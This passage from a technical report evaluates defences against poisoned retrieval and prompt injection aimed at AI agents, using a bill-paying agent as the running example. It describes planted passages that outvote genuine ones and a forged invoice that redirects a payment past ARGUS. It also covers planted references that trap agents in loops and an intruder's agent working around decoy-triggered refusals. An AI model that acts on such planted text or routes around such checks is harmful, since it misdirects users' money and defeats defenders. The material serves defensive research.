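The example optimistically assumes that every genuine passage contains the answer. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that roughly 70% of retrieved documents don't. At that rate, only about two of the seven genuine passages would name an account, and the adversary's three planted passages would win by three votes to two.

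*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns voting into a working defence called RobustRAG. Counting identical answers fails on free text because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone. Each answer can add only one to a keyword's count, so an adversary gains nothing by repeating a word.

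RobustRAG cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection attacks from over 90% to about 10%. Without an attack, it correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about recent news, and the researchers could prove that it would still answer 38% of them correctly whatever the planted text said. The proof covers only a limited number of planted passages, and the evaluation mostly tested one planted passage among ten. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, all several generations old.

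### When memory settles the conflict

TrustRAG also compares the retrieved passages with the model's own knowledge. Its first stage, the clustering filter that can also remove genuine documents, sorts the passages into two groups by vector similarity. It then checks how many words the passages in a group share, to avoid discarding genuine passages grouped with a single planted one. In the second stage, the model generates text about the question from its training alone, compares this text with the remaining passages, and sets aside those that conflict or seem irrelevant.

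Zhou and colleagues tested several defences against a single planted document. The table shows their results for PoisonedRAG attacks on Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model.

| Defence | HotpotQA: attack success | HotpotQA: accuracy without attack | Natural Questions: attack success | Natural Questions: accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 78% | 51% | 69% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 27% | 54% | 9% | 57% |
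| TrustRAG, first stage only | 54% | 74% | 40% | 66% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 13% | 78% | 11% | 69% |

RobustRAG's accuracy fell sharply on HotpotQA, probably because many HotpotQA questions require facts from two passages and the defence has the model read each passage separately. TrustRAG avoided that loss. Its first stage looks for clusters of similar documents, so it does little against a single planted document, and most of the protection comes from what the model already knows.

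That memory was unusually helpful in these tests. Without any documents, the same model answered 70% of the Natural Questions correctly, about the same as with documents. The second stage would probably be much weaker for a question about a local supplier's account number, which the model is unlikely to know.

Newer methods compare sources in other ways. According to *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses a language-processing model to find pairs of passages that contradict each other, then looks for the largest set with no contradictions. If all passages count equally, this gives the same result as the vote. The larger consistent group wins, so six consistent planted passages would beat four genuine ones.

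*PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several groups of three passages from the eight that the retriever returns, and combines the groups in a way meant to limit the effect of any that contain planted text. In its standard test, one of the eight passages is planted, and a random group of three avoids it 62.5% of the time. If the adversary planted three, only 18% of groups would avoid them all.

None of these comparisons helps when the agent has only one source. If the user's latest bill is the only document with an account number, that number wins the vote whether it is genuine or altered. Voting across many passages can also mislead, because each passage counts as a vote and one adversary can write several.

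### Auditing the reasons for a payment

ARGUS, the defence that Weng and colleagues developed alongside AgentLure, checks why an agent wants to do something before letting it happen. With the electricity bill, it would work as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to pay the bill. ARGUS starts an influence graph, which records the texts that led to each action, and enters the system prompt and the user's request as benign. It also derives three invariants from the request. These are limits on the task, for example that the agent may pay only for electricity.
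2. The agent opens the bill. ARGUS adds this action and the bill to the graph, with a link from the request to the action and another from the action to the bill.
3. A small sub-agent divides the bill into spans of text and labels each one benign or anomalous. An order to send an email is anomalous because it has nothing to do with paying a bill. In unclear cases, the sub-agent searches the graph for support. A service charge supposedly required "per compliance policy" has no support if the agent never looked up such a policy.
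4. The agent proposes a payment. ARGUS holds it and traces the amount and the account number back to the spans they came from. A value without a traceable source counts as anomalous.
5. If a value relies on an anomalous span, an entailment check tests whether the benign spans alone would support the same value.
6. A final check compares the whole payment with the invariants. ARGUS then releases the payment, or blocks it and gives the agent a hint, such as to verify the payee and try again.

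ARGUS keeps anomalous spans because deleting them made agents less useful in early tests. The agent can still read them, but it can't use them to justify an action that changes something.

ARGUS cut the attack success rate on AgentLure from 28.8% to 3.8%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 87.5% of tasks with ARGUS and 92.5% without it, a difference of two tasks if each of the 40 ran once. Token use rose by 24%. MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with part of its input hidden and compares the tool calls, cut the attack success rate more, to 1.6%, but its agent completed only 65% of tasks when there was no attack. The agent and ARGUS both used GPT-4o mini, so a stronger model might give different results.

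The defence depends most on its span labels. When the researchers treated each document as one benign span, the attack success rate rose to 25.0%. Removing any of the other checks raised it to between 7.5% and 11.2%.

Weng and colleagues also had people rewrite the attacks with full knowledge of ARGUS, including its prompts and its reasons for blocking each original attack. The success rate rose only to 5.9%. It rose most for attacks that used misleading messages between agents, from 2.5% to 15.0%, perhaps because such messages normally contain claims about what a user wants. Each rewritten attack ran once, and an attacker who could keep revising might do better.

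Even when a defence blocked an attack, the agent often failed to complete the user's task. Under attack, the agent completed 34.1% of tasks with ARGUS, slightly fewer than the 38.4% it completed without it. In at least 62% of attacked runs with ARGUS, neither the user nor the adversary got what they wanted. An adversary who only wants the bill to go unpaid may therefore not need to get past ARGUS.

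ARGUS also does not stop planted text from wasting an agent's effort, because it does not audit read-only actions. Planted references could keep the agent opening one invoice after another.

### An altered fact in a benign span

Suppose an adversary has changed only the account number on the bill. The new number is where an account number should be, and the graph shows that the agent opened the bill because the user asked it to pay, so the sub-agent labels the span benign. ARGUS traces the payment's account number to that span, finds no anomalous support and skips the entailment check. The agent is still paying an electricity bill, so the payment also satisfies the invariants, and ARGUS allows it to go to the adversary's account.

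Weng and colleagues report a failure of this kind among the rewritten attacks. A forged invoice made the adversary's account the only one available, so the payment followed logically from the invoice. They call this a failure of data integrity, because ARGUS checks whether an action follows from a document but not whether the document is authentic.

We can therefore infer little from the 3.8% figure about attacks that replace an account number. AgentLure does include attacks that plant wrong values, and ARGUS kept every kind of attack at or below 7.5%. But the benchmark defines an attack as adding text to a document, which would usually leave the genuine value there to compare with the planted one, whereas replacing an account number removes the genuine value.

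### Tracing harm back to its source

Once someone notices a wrong answer, the operator needs to find the text that caused it. Asking the model to cite its sources is unreliable, because planted instructions can make it cite the wrong ones. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much each text raises the probability of the model's answer.

Testing every combination of texts would take too long, so TracLLM searches in groups. To find the five most influential texts among 200, it can start with ten groups of 20 and score each group's contribution. It then keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and scores the halves. It repeats this until five single texts remain, which takes about six rounds.

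The scoring has to allow for texts that work together or duplicate each other. If two passages each give the same false account number, removing either one barely changes the answer, so both look harmless. TracLLM adds each text to different combinations of the others and averages only the largest increases, such as the top 20%.

TracLLM found 89% of the texts that PoisonedRAG had planted in the Natural Questions collection. Removing them protects later users but can't reverse a payment already made. Like the detectors that measure influence, TracLLM can't distinguish an altered bill from a genuine one, so someone has to know that the payment was wrong before using it to trace the cause.

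A refusal is easier to recognise, and the same approach could in principle find the document that triggered it. If a provider's filter blocks the request, there is no answer to trace, but the harness could resend the task with half the documents removed. With 16 documents, one of which always causes a block, four tests would identify that document.

### Limits on steps and cost

Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed 41 defences published up to October 2025 and found none that protects availability, meaning an agent's ability to finish its work without using excessive resources. They mention attacks that trap agents in endless loops, and note that the defences don't track resource use.

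A limit on steps, tokens or money guarantees a maximum loss, which no detector can do, but the right limit is hard to choose. In Golinelli and colleagues' security challenges, successful runs took 10 to 30 turns, and traps typically added 20. A limit of 30 turns would have cut off some successful runs, while a limit of 50 would have allowed most of the waste.

Separate limits for parts of a task could work better than a single limit on the whole task. A bill-paying agent might follow at most two references to corrected invoices and then ask the user what to do. The agent would waste a few steps instead of all the steps it is allowed, and the user would see the suspicious references. No such limit would catch a false sign that the work is finished, because that makes the agent do too little.

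### Isolating a document that causes a refusal

The harness can keep a refusal trigger out of the main agent's context by using a separate model call to read each document and return only the needed values, such as an amount and an account number. If the model refuses or the provider blocks the call, the main agent records that it couldn't read the document and continues with its other work.

If one of ten bills is bad, isolation lets the agent still pay the other nine. The bad bill remains unpaid unless another tool can extract its details, such as ordinary software that looks for the amount in a fixed place. Isolation also doesn't correct false values, so an altered account number passes through as easily as a genuine one.

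An intruder could also isolate documents by having its agent open each stored secret in a separate call. One of Tracebit's refusal triggers might then stop only the call that opens the decoy, leaving the agent to keep working on the rest, but opening the decoy would still alert the defender.

### Confirming facts through a second channel

When the agent has only one bill to go on, an altered account number gets past all the automatic defences that rely on the bill's content, so the agent needs a second source that the adversary can't alter. For future systems, Weng and colleagues suggest signed records, checks on who issued a document, and comparisons between records. For an electricity bill, the agent could compare the account number with earlier payments or look it up in the customer's online account. Calling a phone number printed on the bill wouldn't be an independent check, because the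 adversary could have changed that number too.

Human approval can serve as the second channel, and ten of the 41 defences in the review involve people in some way. The problems Syed and colleagues list for such systems include approval fatigue, where people who confirm too many requests stop examining them, and automation bias, where people trust the machine too readily. It would therefore make sense to ask users to confirm only facts that are consequential and new. A household paying the same supplier each month would confirm the account number once, and again only if it changed. The confirmation should show where the new number came from, because a user who sees only "Pay electricity bill?" has no reason to object.

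### Defences against each effect

In the table below, an asterisk marks a cell that rests on reasoning about how the defence works, without a measured result behind it.

| Defence | Refusal | False belief | Wasted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | DataFilter might delete an off-topic trigger* | Leaves false facts in place* | Removes orders to continue but leaves false leads* |
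| Fixing the plan in advance | Some model must still read the trigger* | Partial: 8.1–11.6% of AgentLure attacks succeeded | Prevents detours outside the plan* |
| Comparing sources | One refusal costs one vote* | Strong if genuine answers outnumber planted ones; no help with a sole source | No protection* |
| Auditing causes (ARGUS) | Doesn't restore a halted task* | 3.8% of AgentLure attacks succeeded; missed a forged invoice | Doesn't audit reading* |
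| Tracing causes (TracLLM) | Could find the trigger afterwards* | Found 89% of planted texts in one test, after the attack | Could find the false lead afterwards* |
| Step and cost limits | No protection* | No protection* | Cap the loss but may leave the task unfinished* |
| Isolating documents | Keeps one trigger from stopping other work* | No protection* | Helps only if each reading has its own limit* |
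| Second-channel checks | No protection* | Catch false facts if the channel is independent* | Can confirm that a task is finished* |
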